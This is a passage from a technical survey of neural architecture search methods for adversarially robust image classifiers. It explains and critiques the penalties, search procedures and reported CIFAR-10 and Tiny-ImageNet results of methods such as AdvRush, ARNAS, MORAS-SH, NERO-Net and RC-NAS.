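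1. Replace λ<sub>max</sub> with the Frobenius norm of *H*, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. No eigenvalue can exceed it, so lowering it also limits λ<sub>max</sub>. Its square equals the average of ‖*Hz*‖² over random directions *z* drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. Estimate *Hz* from two gradients. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes, so *Hz* ≈ (∇*L*(*x* + *hz*) − ∇*L*(*x*))/*h* for a small step *h*.
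3. Use one direction instead of an average over many. AdvRush takes the direction of the FGSM attack, scaled to length 1: *z*\* = sign(*g*)/‖sign(*g*)‖.

The resulting penalty is

$$R=\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz^*)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|$$

The penalty omits the division by *h* because γ can absorb it. Mok and colleagues set *h* to 1.5 and γ to 0.01. Each entry of *z*\* is ±1/√3,072, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, this step moves each pixel by 0.027, or about 6.9/255. The penalty therefore compares gradients across a distance close to the usual perturbation budget.

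In a two-pixel example, the loss is *x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub>², and its gradient is (2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub> + 4*x*<sub>2</sub>). At the image (0.5, 0.25) the gradient is (1.25, 1.5). Both entries are positive, so *z*\* is (1, 1)/√2. A step of *h* = 0.141 raises each pixel by 0.1 and leads to (0.6, 0.35), where the gradient is (1.55, 2.0). The gradient has changed by (0.3, 0.5). The length of this change, 0.583, is the penalty, and dividing it by *h* gives an estimated curvature of 4.12. The true Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 4), a largest eigenvalue of 4.41 and a Frobenius norm of 4.69, so the estimate is fairly close.

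The same example also shows two weaknesses. First, the estimate depends on the direction of *z*\*. At the image (0.5, −0.25), the gradient is (0.75, −0.5), so *z*\* points along (1, −1). The Hessian is the same there, but the estimate falls to 2.24 because the loss curves less in that direction. Second, the penalty ignores the first-order part of the loss. When the image moves from (0.5, 0.25) to (0.6, 0.35), the loss rises by 0.315, with 0.275 from the gradient and only 0.04 from the curvature. Curvature matters more when gradients at clean images are small, as they tend to be after training has brought the clean loss close to zero.

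There is also a gap between the theorem that Mok and colleagues cite and their search. The theorem relates curvature to worst-case loss for different weights of one architecture, assuming that all of them have the same clean loss. The search compares different architectures after standard training, so it must also assume that an architecture with low curvature at that stage will be more robust after adversarial training, even though adversarial training lowers curvature anyway.

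AdvRush runs for 60 epochs and applies the penalty only in the last ten. Mok and colleagues consider the loss surface of an untrained supernet uninformative, but some training-free scores measure curvature at initialisation.

### Matching clean and attacked outputs

RNAS, the method of Zhu and colleagues, penalises the difference between the supernet's outputs on a clean image and on a perturbed version:

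$$R=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(m(x+\delta),\,m(x)\big)$$

Here *m* is the supernet and *D* measures the difference between two outputs. Zhu and colleagues call their function a similarity metric, but the search minimises it, so it must increase as the outputs move apart. Unlike the penalties above, this one is also part of the inner problem, so the search adjusts both the weights and the architecture parameters to reduce it. The penalty does not use the correct label, so it encourages only stable outputs, and the ordinary loss is still needed for accuracy.

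The maximum makes this a three-level problem. RNAS-max approximates the maximum with PGD-10 and takes 4.3 GPU-days, about 11 times what Zhu and colleagues list for first-order DARTS. A faster version, RNAS-uniform, replaces the attack with random noise from the same perturbation budget and takes 0.5 GPU-days.

Random noise is a very weak substitute for an attack because most of its effects cancel. In a linear unit with *n* weights of size *m*, an attack changes the output by ε*mn*, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε typically changes it by only ε*m*√(*n*/3). For 3,072 inputs, the attack's effect is 96 times as large, so an architecture can be insensitive to noise and still be easy to attack.

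Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After standard training, their two networks were almost equally accurate under FGSM, with 53.67% for the one found using PGD examples and 53.74% for the one found using noise. After adversarial training, their accuracies under PGD-20 were 52.65% and 47.52%, respectively. Testing only the standard-trained networks would have shown no advantage for the PGD-based search, which takes more compute.

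### How much each term improves robustness

The table compares each search with its nearest equivalent that has no robustness term. For RACL, this is PC-DARTS, a version of DARTS that trains the operations on only some of the channels. All networks were tested on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255.

| Search | GPU-days | Attack | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACL | not stated | PGD-10 | 47.36% | 53.29% |
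| AdvRush | not stated | PGD-20 | 52.03% | 53.07% |
| RNAS-max | 4.3 | PGD-20 | 50.45% | 52.65% |
| RNAS-uniform | 0.5 | PGD-20 | 50.45% | 47.52% |
| DSRNA, certified bound | 4.0 | PGD-20 | no comparison | 60.22% |
| DSRNA, Jacobian bound | 0.4 or 1.0 | PGD-20 | no comparison | 59.77% |

AdvRush has the cleanest comparison, because its baseline is the same 60-epoch search with the penalty removed. The penalty added 1.0 point of robust accuracy and 3.3 points of clean accuracy. But the ordinary DARTS network in the same study had a PGD-20 accuracy of 50.45%, 1.6 points below the 60-epoch run without the penalty. Neither search used a robustness term, yet the gap between them was larger than the penalty's effect on robust accuracy. Training settings matter at least as much. Raising the weight decay, which keeps weights small, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in the final training increased the ordinary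 DARTS network's accuracy from 50.45% to 53.14%.

Varying γ gives somewhat better evidence that the penalty works. In five searches with γ increasing from 0.001 to 0.1, PGD-20 accuracy rose at every step, from 52.70% to 53.67%. Clean accuracy peaked at 87.30% with the default γ of 0.01 and fell to about 83% with larger values. The steady rise in PGD-20 accuracy is unlikely to be pure chance, but it totals only about one point.

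RACL's gain of 5.9 points is much larger. Most of it came from randomly sampling α and β, since the search reached 48.12% robust accuracy when it limited the Lipschitz estimate without sampling. The result is also sensitive to ρ, which controls how strictly the search enforces the limit. Robust accuracy was 45.54%, below PC-DARTS, with ρ ten times smaller, and 51.23% with ρ ten times larger, which also lowered clean accuracy by five points to 78.71%.

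RACL's advantage over DARTS nearly disappeared under a different training recipe. Dong and colleagues measured PGD-20 accuracies of 49.34% for RACL and 44.91% for DARTS, a gap of 4.4 points. Mok and colleagues trained both networks with identical settings and measured 50.62% and 50.45%, a gap of 0.2 points, which is within the sampling error of the test.

DSRNA's figures are the highest in the table and the hardest to accept. The paper describes 600 epochs of training without mentioning attacks, and it reports a clean accuracy of about 97.4% for these networks. That accuracy is typical of standard training, but every network that Dong and colleagues tested after standard training had less than 2% accuracy under PGD-10. Either DSRNA's clean and robust accuracies come from differently trained networks or the attack was unusually weak. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture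 Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 49.11% for an adversarially trained DSRNA network, slightly below ordinary DARTS. This is not a direct replication, because that network had 2.0 million parameters, compared with 3.5 million in the original networks.

### Different cells at different depths

The searches above change the objective but keep the DARTS layout, in which every normal cell is identical. Ou and colleagues argue that this layout excludes the best networks for adversarial training. Their method, ARNAS, divides the network into three stages at its two reduction cells. The search designs an "accurate cell", repeated in the first two stages, and a "robust cell", repeated in the last. Ou and colleagues chose these names afterwards, based on the operations each cell tended to contain.

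ARNAS also changes the width of the stages. The usual layout doubles the number of channels at each reduction cell, for proportions of 1:2:4. ARNAS doubles it only once, for 1:2:2, and starts with more channels to keep a similar number of parameters. The final network has 64, 128 and 128 channels. Separate searches with different layouts gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Stages that share a cell | Channel proportions | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
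|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1:2:2 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
| Second and third | 1:2:2 | 81.71% | 52.51% |
| First and third | 1:2:2 | 80.36% | 50.74% |
| First and second | 1:2:3 | 83.04% | 53.03% |
| First and second | 1:2:4 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
| All three | 1:2:4 | 83.16% | 51.82% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy in the table came from changing the channel proportions, although Ou and colleagues emphasise the separate cells. With proportions of 1:2:4, giving the last stage its own cell raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points. Changing the proportions to 1:2:2 then raised it by another 3.5 points. The comparison doesn't show whether separate cells are needed at all, because it lacks a network with one shared cell and proportions of 1:2:2.

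The channel layout also increases the amount of computation the network needs. Early stages process larger feature maps, so extra channels there add a lot of computation but few parameters. The ARNAS network needs 1.27 billion operations per image, compared with 0.67 billion for AdvRush and 0.55 billion for DARTS, although it has only 4.5 million parameters. Some of its advantage may come from the extra computation, as Ou and colleagues suggest.

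ARNAS trains the supernet's weights with PGD-7 and uses two losses for the architecture parameters, one on clean images and one on attacked images. Minimizing a fixed weighted sum of the two can lower one while raising the other. Suppose the gradient of the clean loss with respect to two architecture parameters is (3, 0) and that of the attacked loss is (−1, 1). A small step against their sum, (2, 1), lowers the clean loss but raises the attacked loss, because the dot product (−1, 1)·(2, 1) = −1 is negative.

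ARNAS instead looks for a step that lowers both. If θ is the gradient of the clean loss and θ̄ that of the attacked loss, it finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the two:

$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_{0\le\gamma\le1}\big\|\gamma\theta+(1-\gamma)\bar\theta\big\|^2$$

In the example, γ\* is 5/17 and the average is (0.18, 0.71). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.53, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses equally. If the shortest vector is zero, no small step can improve both losses, and the algorithm leaves α unchanged. In the same search space, replacing a fixed sum with this method raised clean accuracy from 85.04% to 85.92%, and Ou and colleagues report that robust accuracy also rose.

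The method still requires choosing a coefficient. Ou and colleagues multiply the attacked loss by 0.1 before finding the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Unexpectedly, this can increase the attacked loss's influence, because the shortest average gives more weight to the shorter gradient. If the two original gradients are equally long and at right angles, shrinking the attacked one to a tenth makes the final step favour the attacked loss by ten to one. In a fixed sum, the same coefficient would favour the clean loss by ten to one.

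ARNAS's results are mixed on another dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Its network was 54.18% accurate on clean images, 50.00% under FGSM and 21.49% under PGD-20. P-DARTS, whose search had no robustness term, did better under PGD-20 at 22.74%, as did a wide residual network at 24.83%. ARNAS's accuracy under FGSM was close to its clean accuracy but much lower under PGD-20, which resembles catastrophic overfitting. The PGD-20 result contradicts Ou and colleagues' claim, based on the FGSM result, that searched architectures transfer well to harder tasks.

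NADAR keeps an existing backbone with good clean accuracy and searches for cells to add that make it more robust while lowering its clean accuracy as little as possible. In Ou and colleagues' tests, a NADAR network with 4.4 million parameters had a clean accuracy of 86.23% and a PGD-20 accuracy of 53.43%. LRNAS (2025) ranks components by how much they contribute in order to find small networks.

### Drift towards operations with few weights

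DARTS can fill its cells with skip connections. A skip connection is useful from the first batch, before the convolutions have been trained, so early updates tend to raise its share of the mixture. The gradient that reaches a convolution's weights is proportional to the convolution's share, so as that share shrinks, the convolution learns more slowly and falls further behind. DARTS+, a variant that Hosseini and colleagues describe, stops the search early to prevent the resulting collapse in accuracy.

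Robustness terms may strengthen this tendency. Skip connections and average pooling are linear, so they add no curvature of their own, and their Lipschitz constants are at most 1. A search can lower either penalty by using fewer convolutions, and only the ordinary loss discourages this.

Mok and colleagues provide some evidence from 11 architectures. Five came from AdvRush with different values of γ. The other six came from DARTS searches that replaced the curvature penalty with a loss on FGSM or PGD-7 images. The table gives the average number of each operation among the 16 in an architecture's two cells:

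| | AdvRush | Loss on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connections | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Pooling | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Separable convolutions | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Dilated convolutions | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Parameters (millions) | 3.7–4.2 | 2.1–3.0 |
| PGD-20 accuracy | 52.7–53.7% | 46.2–48.8% |

The attacked-image searches drifted towards pooling and dilated convolutions rather than skip connections. These operations displaced separable convolutions, which in this space apply the convolution twice and so have more weights. The resulting networks were less robust than those from ordinary DARTS. Mok and colleagues suspect that the inner and outer problems conflict when one fits clean images and the other attacked ones. The supernet may also have been too small or too briefly trained for its convolutions to become useful against attacks, which would favour operations that need less training.

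A loss on attacked images does not always have this effect. ARNAS uses PGD-7 for both the weights and the architecture parameters, and with the conventional layout it found a network with 51.82% accuracy under PGD-20. Unlike the failed searches, it kept the clean loss as a separate objective and used second-order DARTS, and either difference could explain the better result.

### From the mixture to the final network

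DARTS optimises a weighted mixture of operations on each edge, but the final network keeps only the strongest operation on an edge. If that operation has a share of 0.28, the discarded operations supplied 72% of the mixture's weight. The remaining operation is then used without them, in a network with newly trained parameters.

The mixture can satisfy a robustness constraint that the final network violates. Suppose an edge gives a share of 0.4 to a convolution with a Lipschitz constant of 3, 0.3 to a skip connection and 0.3 to zero. The mixture's bound is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.5. If the search then keeps only the convolution, the bound doubles to 3. Curvature can change even more, because the curvatures of different operations can cancel. For example, an equal mixture of *x*² and −*x*² is flat, although each function is curved.

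The final network is also much larger than the one used in the search. Hosseini and colleagues searched with 8 cells and 16 initial channels, then trained a network of 20 cells and 36 channels. P-DARTS reduces this mismatch by adding cells as the search proceeds. In Mok and colleagues' tests, the network P-DARTS found without a robustness term had a PGD-20 accuracy of 51.32%, compared with 50.45% for ordinary DARTS.

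To check whether the curvature penalty still had an effect after these changes, Mok and colleagues plotted the loss around images for the final AdvRush and P-DARTS networks. The AdvRush surface looked smoother after both standard and adversarial training. The plots are weak evidence that the penalty caused the difference, because they cover only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space and P-DARTS differs from AdvRush in more than the penalty.

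SDARTS-ADV, one of the methods in Hosseini and colleagues' comparison, attacks the architecture parameters α during the search instead of the images. If the loss stays low when α changes, rounding each mixture of operations to a single one should do less damage. RobNet avoids this rounding because it trains and tests only discrete sub-networks.

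## Evolutionary and reinforcement-learning search

Unlike gradient-based searches, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning need only a score for each candidate, so they can use accuracy under a real attack as the score. They also work with complete networks and never have to reduce a mixture of operations to a single one. But they have to score hundreds or thousands of candidates, so each score has to be quick to obtain.

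### One generation of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a group of candidates, called the population, and improves it over many rounds, called generations. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) presents a typical example, MORAS-SH. The search first writes each architecture as a list of 56 numbers, one for each possible edge in the network's four kinds of block. Each block has the same 14 possible edges as a DARTS cell. Each number is 0 for no connection, 1 for a skip connection, 2 for a separable convolution, or 3 for a separable convolution with a skip connection around it. This gives 4<sup>56</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>, possible networks.

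One generation then has three steps:

1. Create new candidates, or children. Recombination (also called crossover) mixes the lists of two parents. In its simplest form, parents that begin 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 0, 2, 1, 0 could produce a child that begins 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Mutation then changes a few numbers at random.
2. Score every child.
3. Select the best candidates from the parents and children together. These form the next population.

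MORAS-SH keeps 100 candidates and uses a mutation probability of 0.02. If this probability applies to each number separately, mutation changes about one of a child's 56 numbers on average. Most children therefore resemble their parents, and the search relies on similar architectures having similar scores.

### Pareto fronts

A search can compare candidates by dominance instead of combining clean and robust accuracy into one score. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other candidate dominates.

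| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 50% | 5 |
| B | 82% | 53% | 5 |
| C | 80% | 48% | 2 |
| D | 81% | 49% | 6 |

A and B each dominate D, because each is smaller and has higher clean and robust accuracy. A, B and C form the Pareto front, since A has the highest clean accuracy, B has the highest robust accuracy and C is the smallest. Choosing among them requires judging how much each objective matters, which the search can leave to the user.

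If size did not count, A, B and D would all dominate C. Counting size as an objective therefore moves C from last place to the front, although the network itself has not changed. Adding objectives generally makes dominance rarer and the front larger, so a large front is not evidence of good networks.

MORAS-SH selects networks with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm. NSGA-II finds the Pareto front, sets those networks aside, finds the Pareto front of the rest, and so on. It then fills the next population with whole fronts, in order, until one no longer fits. From that front, it takes the networks whose scores lie farthest from their neighbours', which keeps the population varied.

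### Kotyan and Vargas's early search

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, scored each architecture by the sum of its clean accuracy and its accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial examples. They had made these examples by attacking other networks without using gradients. Each attack had a limit of 1, 3, 5 or 10 on either the number of pixels changed or the size of the change to each pixel. Attacks that limited the number of pixels produced 59% of the examples.

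Kotyan and Vargas's search begins with 25 random networks and allows unusual designs, such as fully connected layers between convolutions. In each generation, every network produces two children, each with five random mutations. A child competes only with the existing network most similar to it in number of blocks, layers and connections, and replaces that network if it scores higher. This prevents one successful design from taking over the population. To save time, they train the networks on only 1,000 images in nine generations out of ten.

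After standard training, the best network reached 82% accuracy on clean examples and 58% on the stored examples. Kotyan and Vargas also ran two existing search methods, DeepArchitect and SMASH, with the same score, and their networks reached 25% and 18% on the stored examples. The methods also used different search spaces, so this large gap cannot be confidently attributed to the evolutionary algorithm.

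The claim that the evolved network rivals adversarial training has little support. Kotyan and Vargas report no direct attack on the network and describe no separate set of adversarial examples for the final test. About 79% of the stored examples came from attacks on a ResNet, with or without a defence. As in RoCo-NAS, the search may simply have favoured networks unlike the attacked ones, and such networks are common in this search space. The RoCo-NAS network, however, was also attacked directly.

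### MORAS-SH and its two levels of fidelity

Liu and colleagues reduce the computation needed to score candidates. They train one supernet with PGD-7 for 400 epochs, and every candidate uses its weights without fine-tuning. They then test each candidate on only 2,000 of the 10,000 validation images, once without an attack and once under FGSM, and call this the low-fidelity evaluation. FGSM is a reasonable substitute for the slower PGD here because the supernet was adversarially trained, and after such training the two attacks rank networks almost identically in NAS-RobBench-201.

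The third saving is a surrogate model, a small predictor that estimates a candidate's score from its architecture. It learns from high-fidelity evaluations, which use all 10,000 validation images. Its target is the average of a candidate's clean and attacked error rates. The process has four parts:

1. Sample 200 architectures spread across the search space and give each one a high-fidelity evaluation.
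2. Convert each architecture into 128 numbers that describe how information flows through it, and train the surrogate to predict the average error from them.
3. Run 20 generations of NSGA-II with three objectives: low-fidelity clean error, low-fidelity attacked error, and the surrogate's prediction.
4. Choose ten candidates that look promising or whose predictions are uncertain, give them high-fidelity evaluations, and retrain the surrogate. Then return to step 3.

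The surrogate's prediction is only an auxiliary objective, but including it can save a promising candidate that did badly on the 2,000 images.

The name "high fidelity" overstates the accuracy of the more expensive evaluation, which also relies on inherited weights. Using five times as many images reduces the standard error of a 50% accuracy from 1.1 points to 0.5, but it does not reduce the errors that weight sharing causes, which may be larger. The surrogate therefore learns to predict performance inside the supernet rather than performance after full training.

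Liu and colleagues limited the MORAS-SH search to three days, and training its supernet took about two more. They compare this with MSRobNet, which needed about one GPU-day to search after training eight supernets. At two days per supernet, MSRobNet would take about 17 days in total and MORAS-SH about five. But MORAS-SH also fully trained 16 finalists for 110 epochs each, which would add almost nine days at the supernet's rate of 200 epochs a day.

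#### What the surrogate adds

In the ablations, every version of the search ran for three days. The table gives the number of networks on the front when the search ended and the number that remained on it after high-fidelity evaluation. Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of surrogate: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network, and a radial basis function (RBF) model, which predicts from an architecture's distance to 128 reference points.

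| Scores used in the search | On the front at the end | After high-fidelity evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity only | 5 | 5 |
| Low-fidelity only | 13 | 4 |
| MLP surrogate only | 18 | 2 |
| RBF surrogate only | 4 | 3 |
| Low-fidelity and MLP surrogate | 43 | 8 |
| Low-fidelity and RBF surrogate | 91 | 8 |

The fronts in the last two rows are large partly because of the added third objective. Full adversarial training provides more useful evidence. Liu and colleagues used it on the finalists from the low-fidelity search and both combined searches. The four low-fidelity networks averaged 85.0% clean accuracy and 52.4% accuracy under PGD-20, while the 16 networks from the combined searches averaged 85.5% and 52.6%. The surrogate may have improved clean accuracy slightly, but it made almost no difference to robust accuracy.

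The 16 finalists also have similar PGD-20 accuracies, from 52.0% to 53.1%, so the Pareto front offers less choice than its size suggests.

#### Accuracy of the final networks

Liu and colleagues compared these networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained ResNet-18 and the MORAS-SH networks with the same recipe but took the RobNet-free and MSRobNet figures from the original papers.

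| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 83.9% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.8% | 52.7% | 52.6% |
| MSRobNet-1560 | 5.30 | 84.8% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| MORAS-SH, most accurate | 5.60 | 86.0% | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| MORAS-SH, most robust | 5.42 | 85.6% | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The most robust MORAS-SH network has half as many parameters as ResNet-18 and beats it by 1.2 points under PGD-20 and 1.7 points in clean accuracy, a real but modest gain. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 scored only 45.10% under PGD-100, 6.4 points lower than in the MORAS-SH comparison. Differences in training or testing therefore had several times the effect of the search.

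The gain did not transfer reliably to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, five of the six MORAS-SH networks were less robust than ResNet-18 under PGD-100, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that their networks are consistently more robust than hand-designed ones. All six beat ResNet-18 on SVHN, where the best reached 66.3%. That network's accuracy was 85.7% under PGD-7 and was still falling as the number of steps increased, so a stronger attack would probably lower it further.

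### E2RNAS: multiple objectives without evolution

A search can pursue several objectives without a population of architectures. *Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces E2RNAS, a version of DARTS that lowers validation loss and parameter count together. Like ARNAS, it combines the two gradients by taking their shortest weighted average. A minimum parameter count keeps the search from filling the cells with operations that have no weights.

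The search trains the supernet's weights on FGSM examples with a budget of 2/255, but updates the architecture parameters using the loss on clean images. Robust accuracy is therefore not one of the objectives and affects the search only indirectly, through the weights. The search took 0.84 GPU-days, compared with 0.60 for DARTS on the same hardware.

The final network had an accuracy of 9.61% under PGD-10 at 2/255, and the DARTS network had 6.57%. Both accuracies are too low to be useful, even at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. In a comparison of networks of nearly equal size, training the supernet under attack raised the final network's PGD accuracy from 8.91% to 9.61% and lowered its clean accuracy from 97.16% to 95.81%. Without the fixed minimum size, the search produced a network with a third fewer parameters and a PGD accuracy of only 4.39%.

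### NERO-Net: evolution without adversarial training

*NERO-Net*, published in March 2026, evolves networks under standard training to isolate the architecture's own contribution to robustness.

Its search space is much less constrained than a space of repeated cells. A grammar, a set of rules for assembling a valid network, allows 1 to 30 feature-extraction units. Most of these are pairs of convolutions, and the rest shrink the feature maps by pooling. A unit can take its input from any of the five preceding layers. The search also chooses the number of filters in each unit, the activation functions, and up to five fully connected layers at the end.

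*NERO-Net* reports five runs, each with 100 generations and 400 evaluations. Each run starts from NSGA-Net, a network that an earlier evolutionary search had designed for clean accuracy, and three mutated copies of it. In each generation, one parent produces four children. Every candidate trains for 10 to 30 minutes, so the evaluations in one run take 2.8 to 8.3 days if done sequentially.

#### The fitness function

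A candidate's fitness combines clean accuracy *C* with *A*, the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under FGSM at 8/255:

$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{CA}{C+\beta^2A}$$

This resembles the weighted harmonic score of Devaguptapu and colleagues, but with the roles reversed, so larger values of β favour clean accuracy. The search uses β = 4, and its best candidate had *C* = 0.875 and *A* = 0.333, which gives a fitness of 0.798. There, a small gain in *A* raises the fitness only 0.43 times as much as an equal gain in *C*. The ratio is *C*²/(16*A*²), so small gains in *A* raise the fitness more than equal gains in *C* until *A* reaches a quarter of *C*, and less after that.

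The search uses clean accuracy alone as fitness until the population averages 80%, since robustness means little in a network that cannot classify. It also penalises any network that assigns more than 90% of images to one class. Such a network can have an *A* of 100% because no attack changes its prediction. With β = 4 it would score only about 0.11 even without the penalty, but the penalty also saves the computation of attacking it.

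The paper uses FGSM partly because it is fast and partly because, after standard training, stronger attacks would reduce almost every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving no basis for selecting among them.

#### Results before and after adversarial training

The paper retrained the best candidate and NSGA-Net ten times each with the same settings, first by standard training and then by adversarial training with PGD-7. The table gives average accuracy on all CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks at 8/255. Most of the paper's own figures are higher because they exclude images the network misclassifies before the attack.

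| Training | Test | NSGA-Net | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Standard | FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Standard | PGD-20 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | FGSM | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial | PGD-20 | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |

After standard training, the evolved network is 6.8 points better under FGSM, but neither network resists PGD-20. After adversarial training, the evolved network is worse than its starting point on every row, and the gap under AutoAttack is six points. It also has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 3.4 million for NSGA-Net.

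*NERO-Net* suggests that the larger network may need a different adversarial training recipe, which is possible but untested. The result also fits the rank correlations in NAS-RobBench-201, where clean accuracy after standard training predicted final robustness better than FGSM accuracy did. Here too, NSGA-Net had the higher clean accuracy and proved more robust in the end, while the other network had the higher FGSM accuracy. Two networks are not much evidence, but this search made its starting network worse for anyone who plans to use adversarial training.

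The evolved network did better against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. After adversarial training, it kept an accuracy of 59.7% under two of AutoAttack's components, compared with 51.6% for NSGA-Net. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel by only about 2.3/255. The evolved network may therefore resist small changes better and large ones worse, although the paper does not test this.

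The search aims to isolate the effect of the architecture, but it also evolves the optimiser, learning rate and batch size, so a candidate can win through better training settings. The retraining with fixed settings removes this problem from the final comparison, but training settings could still have affected which architectures were selected for it.

### Shrinking a large network with a learned policy

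Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by making high-reward actions more likely. Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, use it to shrink a large "teacher" network. Their method, RC-NAS, learns to adapt the smaller network to the dataset, the attack and the available computation, whereas fixed design rules would shrink every network in the same way.

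The policy receives the teacher's depth and width at each of its three stages and the amount of computation the teacher needs. It also receives a measure of the attack's strength, which is the change in the teacher's output divided by the size of the perturbation. For each stage, the policy then chooses how much of the depth and width to keep, whether to halve the feature maps, and whether to use a block designed for robustness in earlier research.

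The smaller network trains under attack for five epochs and earns the reward

$$r=C(2-C)\,\frac{A_{\text{small}}}{A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where *A* is robust accuracy and *C* appears to be the share of the teacher removed, since Wang and colleagues say that the first factor encourages compression. Removing half of the teacher without losing robust accuracy earns 0.75. Removing three-quarters earns 0.94 if robust accuracy stays the same, so it pays even if robust accuracy falls by up to a fifth, for example from 50% to 40%. A network that exceeds the computation limit earns less, and the penalty grows during training until the reward is −1.

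Wang and colleagues first train the policy on 500 networks across random combinations of teacher, dataset and attack, which takes about 45 hours. The policy then adapts to one combination in ten more rounds, which take 3 to 9.5 hours. Without the initial training, accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 28.55% to 25.94% and varied much more between runs. Leaving out the measure of attack strength lowered accuracy to 23.85%. These ablations suggest that the policy uses what it learns from other tasks, but Wang and colleagues do not compare the policy with a random choice of smaller networks.

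In the reported results, RC-NAS started from a wide residual network with 36.5 million parameters and 51.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and produced a network with 18.8 million parameters and 57.66% accuracy. RobustResNet-A1, a network of similar size built from fixed rules, scored 54.42%.

However, the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe makes the attacked test images against the teacher and then shows them to the smaller network. This measures transfer between networks, as Kotyan and Vargas's stored examples do. Two patterns in the results also look wrong for direct attacks:

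- Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers the RC-NAS network's accuracy under PGD-20 only from 61.05% to 60.15%. The best cell in NAS-RobBench-201 lost 21 points between 3/255 and 8/255.
- On Tiny-ImageNet, the RC-NAS network scores 28.55% under AutoAttack and 22.79% under PGD-20. AutoAttack includes a stronger form of PGD, so it should almost never leave accuracy higher.

The RC-NAS accuracies therefore cannot be compared with those from direct attacks. The advantage over the teacher has the same limitation, because the teacher would face images made specifically to fool it.

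Wang and colleagues also prove that compression improves robustness in a simplified two-layer network, but they assume that the policy removes mostly harmful features, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### How selection magnifies errors

An evolutionary search selects the candidates with the highest scores, so it favors those that score well by chance. Across ten standard training runs of the evolved network in *NERO-Net*, FGSM accuracy varied by about 1.1 points and clean accuracy by about 0.15. If 400 equally robust candidates had random errors of 1.1 points, the best would appear about three points better than average by chance. The errors are probably larger during the search, when training is shorter. *NERO-Net* also found that small changes to an architecture affect its robust accuracy less predictably than its clean accuracy. This makes a robust parent less likely to have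 robust children, so the search loses some of its advantage over random sampling.

Rewards in RC-NAS are even noisier, because each one is based on 256 images. At 50% accuracy, this gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, about the same as the claimed advantage over RobustResNet-A1. The policy can average out this noise over 500 networks, but can barely do so over the ten rounds of RC-NAS's second phase.

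Surrogate models have a similar problem, and it is worst for the candidates with the highest predicted accuracy. Suppose true robust accuracy and the surrogate's error are independent and each have a standard deviation of one point. The highest of 1,000 predictions will be about 4.6 points above the average, but only half of that gap will come from higher true accuracy. The surrogate has also been trained on few architectures as good as the ones the search is meant to find, so its errors on them may be larger than its average error. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by repeatedly testing promising candidates and retraining the surrogate.

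Retraining the surrogate can mislead the search, as Liu and colleagues found when they used the surrogate alone. Each new version may give generally higher or lower scores than the last. A candidate that an earlier version scored too high can then eliminate a better one scored by a later, more accurate version. Liu and colleagues suggest training surrogates to rank candidates instead of predicting their accuracies. Rescoring the whole population after each update would also help, and a surrogate can do that almost instantly.

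More precise scores would not help if the attack is too weak. In *NERO-Net*, 100 generations of selection under FGSM improved FGSM accuracy by 6.8 points but PGD-20 accuracy by only 0.1, so almost all of the gain at 8/255 was specific to the attack used for scoring. An architecture can do well against a single-step attack such as FGSM just because its loss is far from linear. The search could have used PGD with a smaller perturbation budget and still distinguished between candidates. In Jung and colleagues' dataset, the best accuracy under PGD at 1/255 after standard training was about 59%.

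## Scores computed without training

MORAS-SH can score a candidate quickly, but only after about two days of adversarial training for its supernet. A training-free score removes that step as well. The search gives each candidate random weights, passes a small batch of images through it and computes the score from its outputs and gradients. This takes a few seconds per network, compared with an average of 1.84 GPU-hours per network in NAS-RobBench-201.

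### What an untrained network can reveal

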